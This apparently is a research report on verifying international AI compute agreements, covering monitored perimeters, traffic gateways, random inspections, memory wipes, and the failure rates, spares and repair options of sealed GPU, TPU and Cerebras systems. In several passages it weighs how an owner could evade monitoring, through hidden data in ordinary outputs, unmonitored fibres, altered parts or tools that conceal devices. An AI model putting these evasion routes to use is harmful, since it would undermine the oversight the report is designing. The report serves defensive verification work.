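The gateway is meant to stop the results of hidden work from leaving, but the work could still take place inside. It also cannot rule out data hidden in the ordinary answers a cluster sends to its customers. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a busy cluster of 200,000 GPUs could leak about 40 megabits per second this way, enough to remove a 1 TB model in under three days. The remedy is for the verifier to reproduce the cluster's answers exactly, which requires the owner to log details such as the software version and how the cluster grouped requests.

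The gateway also works only if there is no other route out of the building. Cankaya and colleagues assume that physical monitoring will ensure this and leave the method to others.

### Choosing a rack, a pod or a larger perimeter

MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (Cankaya, 2026) describes the data centre itself as the outermost physical perimeter. The verifier can divide the data centre into smaller perimeters around pods or racks, so that less computing equipment can communicate unmonitored inside each one. This costs more because each additional perimeter needs its own walls, filters and taps.

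At a site with 100,000 GPUs in NVL72 racks, for example, one perimeter around the building would mean that all 100,000 could work together without their traffic passing a tap. With perimeters around groups of eight racks, the largest unmonitored group would have 576 GPUs, but the verifier would have to equip 174 enclosures. Perimeters around single racks would reduce the group to 72 GPUs and raise the number of enclosures to nearly 1,400.

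The right unit to secure depends on what the machines do. For running finished models, MIRI considers a pod the largest unit that a verifier would reasonably need, because the heavy traffic between chips stays inside it. Customers' prompts and the answers to them take up only a few gigabits per second, even when every GPU produces thousands of tokens (fragments of words) per second. But operators use some machines to read the prompt and others to write the answer, and a great deal of data passes between them. If those machines are in different pods, the smallest self-contained unit is a pair of pods. An operator could reduce it to one pod by putting both kinds of machine together.

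Training is harder to divide into separate perimeters, because pods that train one model together exchange far more data. The verifier can draw one perimeter around all the pods involved, or it can tap the fast links between them and probably examine only a random sample of the traffic. Smaller perimeters also need stronger defences than the normal traffic suggests, because an owner who accepts somewhat less efficient training could use hidden links much slower than those in an ordinary training run.

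### An enclosure for eight racks

In MIRI's example, a sheet-metal enclosure holds eight GB300 NVL72 racks, a standard building block of NVIDIA's larger clusters. The metal covers at least five sides and has doors for maintenance. Cables, coolant and air pass through channels with at least two right-angle bends, and more sheet metal separates the racks. Filters, sensors and jammers (transmitters that drown out other signals) suppress communication that bypasses the monitored cables. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up through the floor.

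Unlike the sensor-lined walls that Immler and colleagues or Staat and colleagues developed, this enclosure's metal mostly blocks signals. Anyone with a key can open the doors, so guards, tamper-evident cameras, motion sensors and unannounced inspections have to reveal an intrusion. The inspection teams could include people from several organisations, who would also watch one another.

The design is cheap partly because it tolerates a few kilobits per second of hidden communication. At 5 kilobits per second, copying a 70-billion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take more than three years. A 256-bit encryption key could leak at that rate in about a twentieth of a second, so the design is much better suited to controlling large models and training runs than to protecting short secrets.

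MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for each group of eight racks. At $4 million per rack, that is about 0.1 to 0.5 per cent of the value of the equipment inside. The 68 square metres of steel would cost less than $450 before cutting and assembly. Power filters are probably the largest expense, and the estimate is wide because manufacturers now make most of them to order by hand. A group used for training could also need hundreds of devices to convert and re-send optical signals at the boundary. MIRI puts the cost of these devices at a single-digit percentage of the cost of the servers, so monitoring a training cluster could cost more than 1 per cent of the value of its equipment.

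These figures come from a three-week study and assume mass production for AI clusters worldwide. MIRI expects the parties to an agreement would want to build a prototype and have specialists attack it before relying on the design.

The estimate also leaves out guards and inspections. As a rough illustration, a guard post needs about five people to cover every hour of the year, so ten posts at $150,000 per person would cost $7.5 million a year. That is about 0.13 per cent of the value of the racks at a site with 100,000 GPUs, but 23 per cent at a site with eight racks. Guarding a few very large sites therefore costs less, relative to the value of the racks, than guarding many small ones. Once the building has guards, adding smaller perimeters inside it need not require many more.

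### Random inspections

Inspectors cannot take apart every machine in a large data centre, so they would examine a random sample. If a fraction *p* of the units has been altered and the inspectors check *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one altered unit is

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If 5 per cent of units are altered, the probability that 60 inspections miss all of them is 0.95^60, or about 4.6 per cent. The inspectors therefore have about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. This chance hardly depends on the size of the fleet, provided the fleet is much larger than the sample, so it is about the same for a million trays as for ten thousand.

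The advantage disappears when the units are a few large pods. Suppose an owner has 20 TPU pods of 9,600 chips each and has altered 5 per cent of whichever units the inspectors sample. If they sample pods, only one is altered, and they have to inspect 19 of the 20 for a 95 per cent chance of finding it. The table assumes 64 chips per rack and four per board, as in Google's earlier training pods.

| Unit inspected | Units in the fleet | Altered units | Inspections needed for 95 per cent | Chips examined |
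|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board of 4 chips | 48,000 | 2,400 | 59 | 236 |
| Rack of 64 chips | 3,000 | 150 | 58 | 3,712 |
| Pod of 9,600 chips | 20 | 1 | 19 | 182,400 |

The owner has altered 9,600 chips in every row, but inspectors who sample boards can detect this by examining about 0.1 per cent of the fleet. A verifier with a pod-sized perimeter could still sample boards inside it, which works if cheating requires changes to many boards but not if the owner needs only one hidden connection through the wall. If one of 4,200 optical fibres leaving a hall bypasses the taps, checking 60 fibres at random has a 1.4 per cent chance of finding it. The inspectors would have to check every fibre and then make sure nobody added another.

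The formula also assumes that inspectors recognise every altered unit they examine. If they recognise only half, 60 inspections at the same 5 per cent rate have a 78 per cent chance of finding one, and it takes 119 inspections to get back to 95 per cent. These figures also assume that misses are random. If the owner has found a hiding place that the inspectors' methods cannot reveal, more inspections of the same kind will not help.

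More thorough inspections cost more. MIRI suggests that inspectors could check the outside of most pods, open some servers, X-ray components and take a few machines away to dismantle completely. Destroying ten racks would cost tens of millions of dollars each time. At $4 million per rack, destroying 60 racks would cost $240 million, while destroying 60 compute trays would cost roughly $13 million if the price of a rack is divided evenly among its 18 trays. MIRI is unsure whether a skilled inspector or a skilled cheat would have the advantage in such a thorough search, but uncertainty about what inspectors can find might deter cheating.

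Checking the verifier's own monitoring equipment should be easier, because its designers can make changes easy to see. MIRI proposes setting some of the electronics in transparent resin filled with reflective particles. Inspectors would record the particles' positions, and anyone who replaced the block would have to reproduce the same random pattern. This protects the device after manufacture but does not show that it was sound to begin with.

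### A perimeter around a TPU pod

A TPU pod suits a room-sized perimeter better than an NVL72 does, because its fast network already extends across the hall. Cankaya and colleagues mention TPUs only in a footnote, where they suggest placing part of the gateway's processing lower in the network, "perhaps one per pod". Google's published hardware details are a better guide to how the approach would fit TPU pods.

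MIRI's eight-rack enclosure would be awkward for TPU racks because about a quarter of each rack's link capacity leads to optical switches elsewhere in the hall. If the switches were outside the enclosure and the links were as fast as those of Google's previous TPU, about 150 TB/s would cross the enclosure's walls. The verifier would have to tap that traffic or leave a large gap in its monitoring.

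If the perimeter surrounds all 150 racks and the switches, this traffic stays inside. Google can then regroup the chips without changing the perimeter, and the verifier can monitor what leaves without knowing how the switches' mirrors are set. The drawback is that up to 9,600 chips can work together unobserved.

The verifier would still have to deal with the networks that leave the hall. If a pod trains a model by itself, the operator could disconnect Virgo, the network between pods, and leave only the monitored connections to storage and other services. If several pods train together, the perimeter has to include all of them or the verifier has to tap Virgo. At roughly 840 TB/s for one pod, the traffic would be too much to record in full, so the taps would have to sample it.

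Pods that serve customers are much easier to monitor. Cankaya and colleagues assume that a Hopper GPU produces 2,000 tokens per second and that each token takes up 200 bytes, including its packaging. At that rate, the 1,152 chips of a TPU 8i pod would send out about 0.5 GB/s. Even if each chip were ten times as fast, the total would be about 5 GB/s.

Inspectors would also need to know the building's layout. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests borrowing a practice from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check a nuclear facility's design and visit during construction to rule out hidden rooms and pipes. In a TPU hall, inspectors would look for hidden computers and unrecorded fibres. These are much easier to find before thousands of cables are in place, so existing halls would probably be harder to verify than new ones.

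A model trained secretly inside the hall could stay there until the owner found a way to get it out. As an additional defence, Cankaya suggests memory wipes, in which the verifier fills a machine's memory with random data and then asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments. A machine that can return all of them quickly enough has no room left for a hidden model. He expects a wipe to take tens of minutes for a pod's working memory and hours for its drives, during which the pod could do little else. The verifier would also have to make sure the machine was not fetching the answers from elsewhere, and nobody appears to have demonstrated the timing method needed to tell one server's memory from another's over a network.

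### Dependence on continued access

A guarded hall needs staff whom both sides accept for as long as the agreement lasts. The owner will worry that these staff might steal models or sabotage machines. Nuclear inspections offer a partial precedent, since representatives of the host country accompany the inspectors throughout. A neutral organisation might be easier for the owner to accept, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that it could take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence services of a major state. Each side would also have to guard against bribery.

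Even a brief loss of access would harm this approach more than one based on sealed boxes, which inspectors could still trust if they returned to find them intact. MIRI's steel enclosure has working doors, so an owner could open one, add a connection and close it again. After a month without guards or trustworthy camera footage, inspectors would have to search the hall again before relying on later records. They still could not be confident about what happened during that month unless other evidence covered it.

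The approach works best against a covert adversary, who has to get past guards, cameras, taps and inspectors without being detected by any of them. An owner can build a replica of the hall and practise, but Cankaya argues that the attack would still have to defeat all the defences at once, every time. This argument is weaker if the same few people control several of the defences, because a guard who can let someone through a door may also be able to explain away an alarm.

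Ambiguous alarms would help a covert adversary too. A hash mismatch could result from cheating or a faulty memory chip. If the parties routinely accept technical explanations, an owner can cheat and blame the equipment, but Cankaya warns that the agreement will soon collapse if they treat every fault as a violation. He wants them to agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive investigations to determine the cause, but he has not yet worked out what these should be.

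Guards, taps and inspections offer almost no protection against an adversary who acts openly. A government that expels the inspectors keeps all the accelerators, which still work, and any model it has secretly trained and stored in the hall. Thieves or soldiers who seize the hall can remove the chips and use them elsewhere. The verifier would probably learn of the breach at once but could not disable anything.

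Stopping a chip from being used after it is seized requires a mechanism that travels with it. The RAND paper describes locks that would make chips or servers block forbidden work, or slow down unless they regularly received a new licence. These locks could keep working after an accelerator left the hall if the new owner could not remove them. A guarded hall could contain accelerators with such locks, but the locks would depend on the chip security or sealed enclosures that Cankaya hopes to avoid relying on.

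## How often a sealed system would have to be opened

Petrie and Aarne think an enclosure that nobody can open could hold many accelerators only if faults needing maintenance were extremely rare, or if it held enough spares to keep working after a few such faults. Solid-state drives already use spare memory to replace regions that fail. Petrie and Aarne expect spares to be simpler to use in an NVL72, where every GPU connects to central switches, than in a TPU pod, where data for one chip passes through others. The best evidence on how often accelerators need maintenance comes from the operators of large clusters.

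### Interruptions in large GPU clusters

The most widely quoted figures come from Meta's training of its Llama 3 405B model on up to 16,384 H100 GPUs. The job stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours, and Tom's Hardware attributed half of the failures to faults in the GPUs and their memory. At that rate, 100 GPUs would have about 17 interruptions a year.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a later Meta job on about 32,000 GPUs, which had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. If each server held the usual eight GPUs, that is about 10 interruptions a year per 100 GPUs, and the 678 interruptions the paper lists would cover about ten weeks. The table scales that list to 72 GPUs, the number in an NVL72 rack, although Meta's GPUs were probably in ordinary servers.

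| Cause | Interruptions | Expected per 72 GPUs in a year |
|---|---|---|
| GPU memory, computing circuits and thermal parts | 214 | 2.4 |
| PCIe devices, including some GPUs | 122 | 1.4 |
| Network switches and cables | 36 | 0.4 |
| Drives | 30 | 0.3 |
| Server memory and cooling | 4 | Under 0.1 |
| Software, timeouts, reboots, maintenance, numerical errors and unknown causes | 272 | 3.0 |
| Total | 678 | 7.6 |

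The failure rate in one job isn't a safe estimate for another. Salpekar and colleagues also report a failure every 18 minutes at 100,000 GPUs, or about 29 a year per 100 GPUs, which is nearly three times the rate in the smaller job. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025), a study of how failures affect large groups of linked GPUs, cites a cluster of 16,000 A100s in which the failure rate varied by a factor of seven.

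There is no clear sign that newer GPUs fail less often. *From Detection to Recovery* (Lablup, 2026), by a company that makes software for managing AI clusters, covers 504 B200 GPUs in 63 servers. It records 17 failures in 55 days, or about 22 a year per 100 GPUs. With so few failures, the 95 per cent confidence interval is wide, from about 13 to 36.

### Faults that need a new part

An interruption requires opening a sealed enclosure only if someone has to touch the hardware. Operators can restart a program, reset a GPU or reboot a server over the management network while the enclosure stays shut.

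Many faults need only a reset or restart. Ten of the 17 failures in Lablup's cluster came with an error code from the GPU's driver. NVIDIA recommends resetting the GPU for six of them, rebooting the server for two and restarting the program for two. It doesn't recommend replacing a part straight away for any of the ten, though a fault that keeps coming back may lead to a replacement.

The gap between errors and replacements is much wider over a longer period. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Ranjan and colleagues, 2025) covers 855 days of operation of Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and 63,253 errors from its 848 Ampere GPUs, the generation before Hopper. Most were memory errors of one kind, almost all from a single GPU. Without those, each server still had an error about once a week. But the most serious memory faults affected only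 six to ten GPUs, which Cui and colleagues think the staff probably replaced, a rate of 0.3 to 0.5 per cent of the GPUs per year.

Some faults require opening the enclosure even though no part needs replacing. When a GPU drops off its server's internal bus, for example, the cause is often a loose connection or a contact damaged by repeated heating and cooling, and a technician may only have to reseat the GPU. Delta had 31 of these errors, about 1.6 a year per 100 GPUs, and a reset may have fixed some of them.

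Automatic recovery can also hide a broken part. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes the training of an AI model, counts 99 failures in one large deployment. Software resolved 89 of them automatically. One method is to move work from a failed machine to a healthy one. In a sealed rack, the failed machine would still be there, and the rack would have one fewer healthy machine to take over after another failure.

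None of these figures is a direct count of the GPUs that technicians replace in a year, so the rate can only be roughly bounded. Delta's memory faults give a low estimate of 0.5 per cent a year, which leaves out GPUs replaced for other reasons. Meta's data give a high estimate of 3.3 per cent, which assumes that every interruption Salpekar and colleagues attribute to a GPU or its memory led to a replacement. That estimate rises to 5.2 per cent if all the PCIe faults were in GPUs too.

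IBM's failure rates appear to be towards the high end. *ReviveMoE* (2026), a paper on recovering from hardware failures, cites IBM failure rates of 2 to 5 per cent a month, with many failures needing repair by the vendor. It is unclear what unit the percentages refer to. If they are percentages of eight-GPU servers, and each failure involved one GPU, then 3 to 7.5 per cent of GPUs failed a year.

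The 3.3 per cent figure is probably the best of these for planning, because it comes from a large fleet of modern GPUs. It is likely somewhat too high, since resets must have fixed some of the faults.

Sealing a machine might reduce its failure rate, because technicians sometimes cause faults. Microsoft's Project Natick ran servers in a sealed underwater capsule for two years. According to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), less than 1 per cent failed, about an eighth of the rate on land. Explanations include the capsule's nitrogen atmosphere and the absence of people who might bump machines or pull out cables. An eightfold reduction would cut a 5 per cent annual failure rate to about 0.6 per cent, but expecting this in a rack of GPUs would be optimistic. Nitrogen may slow corrosion, but it probably does little to stop memory chips from failing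 under heavy load.

### Switches, cables, power and cooling

There is little evidence from NVL72 racks themselves. Patel and Nishball's *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (August 2025) reported that the GB200 racks' copper backplane was still not very reliable, even after operators had run the racks for an extended test period. It also reported that the tools for finding backplane faults were poor and that nobody had yet completed a large training run on these racks. This was early in the product's life, and NVIDIA has since released newer versions. It is unclear whether any operator has published failure counts for a fleet of NVL72s.

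Backplane faults are a particular problem for a rack-sized enclosure because the backplane serves all 72 GPUs, so spare GPUs do not help. The same is true of the NVLink switches, which *Beam Model Technical Report* identifies as the cause of most NVLink faults in its clusters. NVLink errors were the largest named category in Lablup's cluster, with 5 of the 17 failures. In a much larger ByteDance fleet that Lablup uses for comparison, they made up only 1.7 per cent, so the share evidently depends heavily on the hardware and on how the operator detects faults.

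If one of an NVL72's 18 switch chips fails and the rack can route traffic around it, every GPU loses one of its 18 connections, or about 6 per cent of its NVLink bandwidth. If a whole switch tray fails, the loss is 11 per cent. The rack could stay sealed after either failure if its owner accepted the lower bandwidth.

Connections to the outside network fail often enough to affect maintenance. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from the Chinese cloud company Alibaba, where 0.057 per cent of the links between network cards and the nearest switch fail each month. At that rate, a rack with 72 such links would have about a 39 per cent chance of at least one failure in a year. However, technicians can replace the cable and the switch at the far end without opening the enclosure, because both are outside it.

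Only the network cards would have to be inside the sealed system. *From ASIC to Fleet* (2026) reports 0.2 to 0.9 failures per 1,000 servers a month for a network card that a large data-centre operator designed for its own servers. At that rate, the 18 compute trays of an NVL72 would have one failure every 5 to 23 years. Failures would probably be more frequent than that, because each GB300 tray has several network cards.

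Cooling caused only 2 of Meta's 678 interruptions. That count is weak evidence about liquid-cooled racks, which have hoses, couplings and sometimes pumps that can leak or wear out. There seem to be no public figures on how often they do. Power faults are more common in some clusters. *Beam Model Technical Report* attributes most failures in one group of machines to power faults, which the hardware provider fixed promptly. In a sealed rack, such a repair would be quick only if the faulty part was outside the wall.

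### The odds with and without spares

Suppose each GPU has a probability *r* of needing replacement within a year, independently of the others. The chance that all *N* GPUs in an enclosure last the year is

(1 − *r*)^*N*.

At the earlier illustrative rate of 5 per cent a year, the chance of a year without a failure is 81 per cent for a tray of four and 2.5 per cent for a rack of 72. At 3.3 per cent, it is 87 per cent for the tray and 9 per cent for the rack. The chance of four years without a failure at 3.3 per cent is 58 per cent for the tray and almost zero for the rack.

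The formula also shows how rare failures would have to be for Petrie and Aarne's first condition to hold. A rack without spares would have a 95 per cent chance of lasting four years only if no more than about 1 in 5,600 GPUs failed each year. The low estimate of the failure rate from Delta is 28 times as high.

Spares make a large difference. If *k* of the *N* GPUs are spare, the enclosure keeps its full working capacity as long as no more than *k* fail. The binomial formula gives the chance of this:

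*P* = Σ C(*N*, *j*) *p*^*j* (1 − *p*)^(*N* − *j*), summed from *j* = 0 to *k*.

Here C(*N*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* GPUs from *N*, and *p* is the chance that a GPU fails during the whole period. For one year, *p* = *r*. For four years, *p* = 1 − (1 − *r*)^4, which is 18.5 per cent when *r* is 5 per cent. The table gives results for a rack of 72 GPUs, some of them spare.

| Spare GPUs | 5% a year, 1 year | 5% a year, 4 years | 3.3% a year, 1 year | 3.3% a year, 4 years | 0.5% a year, 1 year | 0.5% a year, 4 years |
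|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | Under 0.1% | 9% | Under 0.1% | 70% | 24% |
| 2 | 30% | Under 0.1% | 57% | 0.4% | 99% | 83% |
| 4 | 71% | 0.1% | 91% | 4% | Over 99.9% | 99% |
| 8 | 99% | 6% | 99.9% | 44% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 16 | Over 99.9% | 83% | Over 99.9% | 99% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

Eight spares are therefore plenty for one year at any of these rates, but enough for four years only at the lowest rate. At 3.3 per cent, a rack without spares would have its first GPU failure after about five months on average. A rack with eight spares would run for about four years on average before it needed opening, but 56 per cent of such racks would need opening within four years.

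Keeping eight GPUs spare is also convenient because developers often split each layer of a model evenly across a group of GPUs, and 64 is easier to divide by than 72. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* examines the case where there are no spares and a job needs every GPU in a group of 64. If 0.1 per cent of the GPUs in a cluster are out of service, about 6 per cent of the groups contain one of them and cannot run the job as planned. In the paper's simulation, which used failure rates from Llama 3 and assumed that hardware repairs took three to five days, at least 0.1 per cent of the GPUs were out of service 81 per cent of the time.

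The cost of the spares depends mostly on how long the enclosure has to stay shut. For a 95 per cent chance of lasting four years, a rack would need 4 spares at the low failure rate, 14 at 3.3 per cent and 19 at 5 per cent. With 14 spares in a 72-GPU rack, the owner would pay 24 per cent more for each of the other 58 GPUs, which is above the 20 per cent that Petrie and Aarne think would be acceptable even with strong support from senior leaders. If inspectors and technicians opened every rack once a year and replaced whatever had failed, five spares would be enough at 3.3 per cent, and the extra cost would fall to about 7 per cent.

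These costs are upper estimates, because the spare GPUs need not sit idle. An owner could use all 72 from the start and give the rack smaller jobs as GPUs fail. But operators also need spare capacity to cover for servers that are temporarily out of service. Cui and colleagues estimate that this would take 5 to 20 per cent more hardware. One of Delta's servers was unavailable for 23 hours after a fault that needed only a reboot.

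Sealing each tray separately does not reduce the number of failures. At an annual GPU failure rate of 3.3 per cent, an NVL72 would still have two or three failed GPUs a year. Its owner would have to replace a sealed tray for each failure, along with the three working GPUs in that tray.

### Faults that are not independent

The binomial formula overstates how well spares will cover failures when one fault disables several GPUs. The four GPUs in an NVL72 compute tray share host processors, power and cooling. When a single GPU needed a reset, Delta's staff reset the whole server to keep the software consistent. About one in seven of the NVLink errors that Cui and colleagues counted affected two or more GPUs.

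If any GPU failure puts its whole tray out of use, eight spare GPUs amount to only two spare trays, and three failures in different trays are more than they can cover. The chance that the rack lasts one year then falls from 99 to 32 per cent at a GPU failure rate of 5 per cent a year, and from 99.9 to 60 per cent at a rate of 3.3 per cent. Software that can keep using three GPUs in a tray after the fourth has failed may therefore help a sealed rack more than extra spares would.

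Faults also cluster in a few bad machines. Three of Lablup's 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators left a server out of a job, sometimes because it had slowed down rather than stopped. At Meta, 37 interruptions from numerical errors came from seven servers. This clustering helps a sealed rack in one respect, because a hundred faults in one bad GPU use up only one spare.

But clustering makes racks differ from one another. Suppose half of all racks have a failure rate of 1 per cent and the other half 9 per cent, for an average of 5 per cent. About 24 per cent of racks would then have no failures in a year, compared with 2.5 per cent if every rack had the average rate. But 10 per cent of racks would need more than eight spares, compared with 1 per cent. An operator who didn't know which racks had the higher rate would have to give all of them more spares.

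A shared defect can affect many racks at once. Salpekar and colleagues traced an increase in drive failures to a firmware fault that left the drives unable to write data. If every rack in a sealed fleet had the same faulty drives, spares of the same model would probably fail too. Technicians might have to open all the racks within a few weeks unless they could fix the firmware remotely.

Testing before sealing should remove some of the weakest parts. Most of Delta's serious memory faults appeared during its test phase. An owner could run a rack under heavy load for several weeks and replace whatever failed before sealing the enclosure. The calculations above use a constant failure rate, so they may overestimate failures in the first year of a well-tested rack and, if parts have begun to wear out by then, underestimate them in the fourth.

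### Spare cubes in a TPU pod

Google's experience with its fourth-generation TPUs is a good test of Petrie and Aarne's claim that spares suit an NVL72 better. Each pod had 48 optical switches and 4,096 chips, with four chips to a machine and 64 chips to a rack-sized cube. *Resiliency at Scale* (Zu, Ghaffarkhah and colleagues, 2024) reports that 0.08 per cent of the machines in an average pod failed each day, along with 0.005 per cent of the cables between chips and 0.04 per cent of the optical switches. At those rates, about five of a pod's 1,024 machines failed every six days, and one optical switch failed about every seven weeks.

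When a machine fails, Google stops using its whole 64-chip cube for large jobs, because the links inside a cube are fixed. The optical switches can then connect a healthy cube in its place. According to a copy of Google's report posted on HackerNoon, Google kept a few cubes in each pod as standbys and for maintenance while training Gemini Ultra, and the switches took about 10 seconds to rearrange the cubes.

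A few standbys are enough because technicians keep repairing the failed cubes. If each repair took three days, an average of 2.5 of the 64 cubes would be out of service at any time. The standbys, the repairs and routing that can avoid a failed optical switch kept Google's pods available 99.98 per cent of the time. In the previous generation, which had no optical switches, availability dropped steeply as jobs grew towards a pod's full 1,024 chips.

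The position is very different if nobody can open the racks, because failed chips cannot be replaced. No comparable replacement rate is available for TPUs. If they failed at the low GPU estimate of 0.5 per cent a year, 73 per cent of the cubes would have no failed chips after one year and 28 per cent after four. At 3.3 per cent a year, only 12 per cent would be intact after one year. An NVL72 with eight spares would almost certainly last four years at the low rate.

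Petrie and Aarne's claim therefore holds for an enclosure around a single rack. An NVL72 with a failed GPU loses only that GPU, or at worst a tray, while a failed TPU makes all 64 chips in its rack unusable for any job that spans several racks. The other chips in the rack are still useful, since Google also runs small jobs on one or a few machines, but the owner of a sealed pod presumably wants it for large jobs.

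Optical switches can bypass a failed cube in a pod, but not a single bad chip inside a cube. If the boundary surrounds a hall where technicians can work on the racks under observation, they can repair the failed cube routinely while the job continues on a standby. The switches would also help if the owner could remove a whole sealed rack and connect another.

The optical switches can fail too, and each one connects to every cube in the pod. Software can route data around the missing links, which slowed training steps by 0.5 to 8.6 per cent in Google's tests. Both kinds of machine can therefore keep running at reduced speed after losing a switch. In a guarded hall, someone can walk up to the optical switch and repair it, but the NVLink switches would be inside the sealed rack.

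### Spare cores on a wafer

Some defects are unavoidable on a piece of silicon as large as a wafer-scale engine, so Cerebras makes each core very small and adds spare cores and extra links between them. After manufacture, it tests the wafer, disables the defective cores and routes connections around them, so that the 900,000 working cores appear to software as a regular grid.

This method was designed to make production affordable, and it is less clear how much it helps once a wafer is in use. In principle, it could also handle a core that fails later. The operator would stop the job, mark the core as bad, let a spare take over and restart from saved data, all without opening the enclosure. If the spares left after manufacture equalled 1 per cent of the working cores, there would be 9,000 of them. It is unclear whether customers' machines can replace a failed core this way, and Cerebras does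 not seem to have published failure counts for delivered machines.

The wafer also has no high-bandwidth memory, the part that caused the most interruptions at Meta (155 of 678). The SRAM inside the GPUs caused 8. The wafer uses only SRAM and has far more of it than a GPU, so it will have more SRAM faults, but each should affect only a small part of the wafer.

Spare cores cannot make up for failures in the parts around the wafer, such as the 84 power converters on the circuit board behind it. If each converter had a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in a year, the chance of at least one failure would be 8 per cent. At 0.5 per cent each, it would be 34 per cent. These rates are only illustrations, and a failed converter might not stop the machine if its neighbours could supply enough power. The flexible connector and the seals of the cold plate could also fail, and either fault could disable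 the whole wafer.

A sealed CS-3 would probably need opening more often than a sealed CS-4 backpack, because its power supplies would also be inside the wall. Network connections are a smaller problem for both. At Alibaba's link failure rate, there is about an 8 per cent chance that at least one of a CS-3's 12 links would fail in a year, and the fault might well be in a cable outside the wall.

Spares for these parts are expensive. A CS-4 rack holds three wafers, so an owner who kept one in reserve would pay 50 per cent more per working wafer. Without a reserve, if each backpack had a 10 per cent chance of needing repair in a year, the rack would have a 27 per cent chance of losing at least a third of its capacity at some point that year.

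## How a sealed system could be repaired

Spares delay the need to open a sealed machine, but few large machines would last their working lives without a repair. Petrie and Aarne want a design that either tolerates some failed parts or allows regular maintenance. Maintenance is harder to secure, because a technician replacing a part has the same access as an attacker.

### Ordinary repairs today

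Replacing a compute tray in Lenovo's GB300 NVL72 requires a trained technician. According to Lenovo's *Remove a compute tray*, the technician powers off the tray, disconnects its cables and slides it onto a lift. The technician then caps the four NVLink connectors and two coolant couplings, blows out the coolant with compressed air for about five minutes, and fills the tray with nitrogen for shipping. The technician writes the date, time, gas pressure and their name on a tag, bags the tray and applies a tamper label. The customer removes the drives before the tray goes back.

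Switch trays need much the same equipment, according to Lenovo's *Remove an NVLink switch tray*. Lenovo's *Hardware replacement procedures* also reserves replacement of the coolant manifolds, the backplane's cable cartridges and the metal power bar for trained technicians, but customers can replace power supplies themselves.

In the service manual for its DGX GB200, an earlier NVL72, NVIDIA (2025) offers customers only three replacement parts: power supplies, the modules that manage them, and cache drives. The power supplies are redundant, so the rack keeps running while someone swaps one. Replacing a drive means powering down its tray, which idles four GPUs. NVIDIA recommends following servicing with a stress test, which takes about 20 minutes if it covers every component.

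NVIDIA says technicians can hot-swap trays in the newer Vera Rubin rack without interrupting active work. In the same account, it says that a compute tray has to go offline during maintenance. Both statements can be true if the other 17 trays keep running, but a job that was using the offline tray's four GPUs has to move or stop. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* gives settings for groups of 72, 68 and 64 GPUs, which suggests that a rack can run with one or two trays missing.

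NVIDIA's figure for the time saved by the cable-free trays is less clear. In one place, NVIDIA says they cut service time by up to a factor of 18. In another, it applies the factor of 18 to assembly and says service time falls "significantly". The assembly figure is probably the measured one, so a planner shouldn't assume repairs will be 18 times as fast.

A failed TPU board affects more chips than a failed NVL72 tray, because the other chips in its 64-chip rack cannot take part in large jobs until technicians repair the board. To replace it, they presumably have to disconnect its coolant and its copper links to neighbouring boards. If only the host processor has failed, the board may be able to stay in place, but its four chips are useless until the host works again.

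How a Cerebras system is repaired depends on whether the fault is in the wafer assembly. On a CS-4, technicians can reach the power supplies and change network modules on site. Taking apart the stack of wafer, cold plate and circuit board in a data hall would be risky, so Cerebras would more likely exchange the whole backpack and repair the old one at a factory. On a CS-3, a technician servicing the pumps or power supplies has to work inside any wall around the chassis.

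### Five repair procedures

The owner of a sealed machine has five main options, some of which can be combined. The table applies them to an NVL72 with one failed GPU.

| Procedure | GPUs offline | Who must attend | Evidence that survives | What an owner could hide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never open the rack | The failed GPU or its tray, permanently | Nobody | The original seal and the full record | A working GPU reported as dead, if monitoring of it stops |
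| Replace the whole sealed rack | 72 during the exchange | Movers, and inspectors at both ends of the journey | The old rack's seal and record, if it stays shut in transit | Working GPUs diverted from the removed rack |
| Seal trays separately inside a sealed rack | 4, if the rack can run with its door open | A technician and an inspector | The seals on the other 26 trays | A tap on the cables between trays |
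| Keep failure-prone parts outside the wall | None for a redundant part | An ordinary technician | The original seal and the full record | A replacement part built to disturb the power or carry signals |
| Open before witnesses, inspect and reseal | 4 to 72 | A technician, an inspector and the owner's representative | The record up to the opening, and video of the work | A small device, or an altered part fitted as a replacement |

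Never opening the rack gives the cleanest evidence, but most of its GPUs will still work when the owner retires the rack, and someone will then have to destroy them or account for them.

Exchanging the whole sealed unit works best for small units. The trays alone in an NVL72 weigh about 675 kilograms by Lenovo's figures, so moving a rack is a substantial job. If a rack has eight spare GPUs and is sent back after its ninth failure, 63 working GPUs go with it. Inspectors would have to follow the rack to a depot, where technicians could open it under supervision. In a TPU pod, the optical switches could connect a replacement rack in seconds. In a CS-4, the natural unit to exchange is a single backpack.

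Two layers of seals combine easy repair with stronger protection. An inspector opens the outer door, and a technician pulls out one sealed tray without opening the others. Traffic between trays must be encrypted because opening the door exposes the backplane. It must stay encrypted after the door closes, because someone could have left a tap behind. The owner therefore has to buy two sets of walls and accept the slowdown from encryption.

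Moving pumps and power supplies outside the wall is worthwhile with any of the other procedures, but it can't replace them, because GPUs and their memory cause a large share of hardware faults and have to stay inside. Drives are a harder case because one 3.84 TB drive, the size Lenovo fits in its trays, can hold three copies of a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. If technicians can remove drives freely, everything on them has to be encrypted with a key that never leaves the enclosure.

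Opening the system in front of witnesses is the most flexible procedure and depends most on people. The tools for a tray replacement include an air compressor, a coolant pump, a nitrogen cylinder and a lift, any of which could conceal a small device. Inspectors would probably want to supply the tools or keep a checked set on site.

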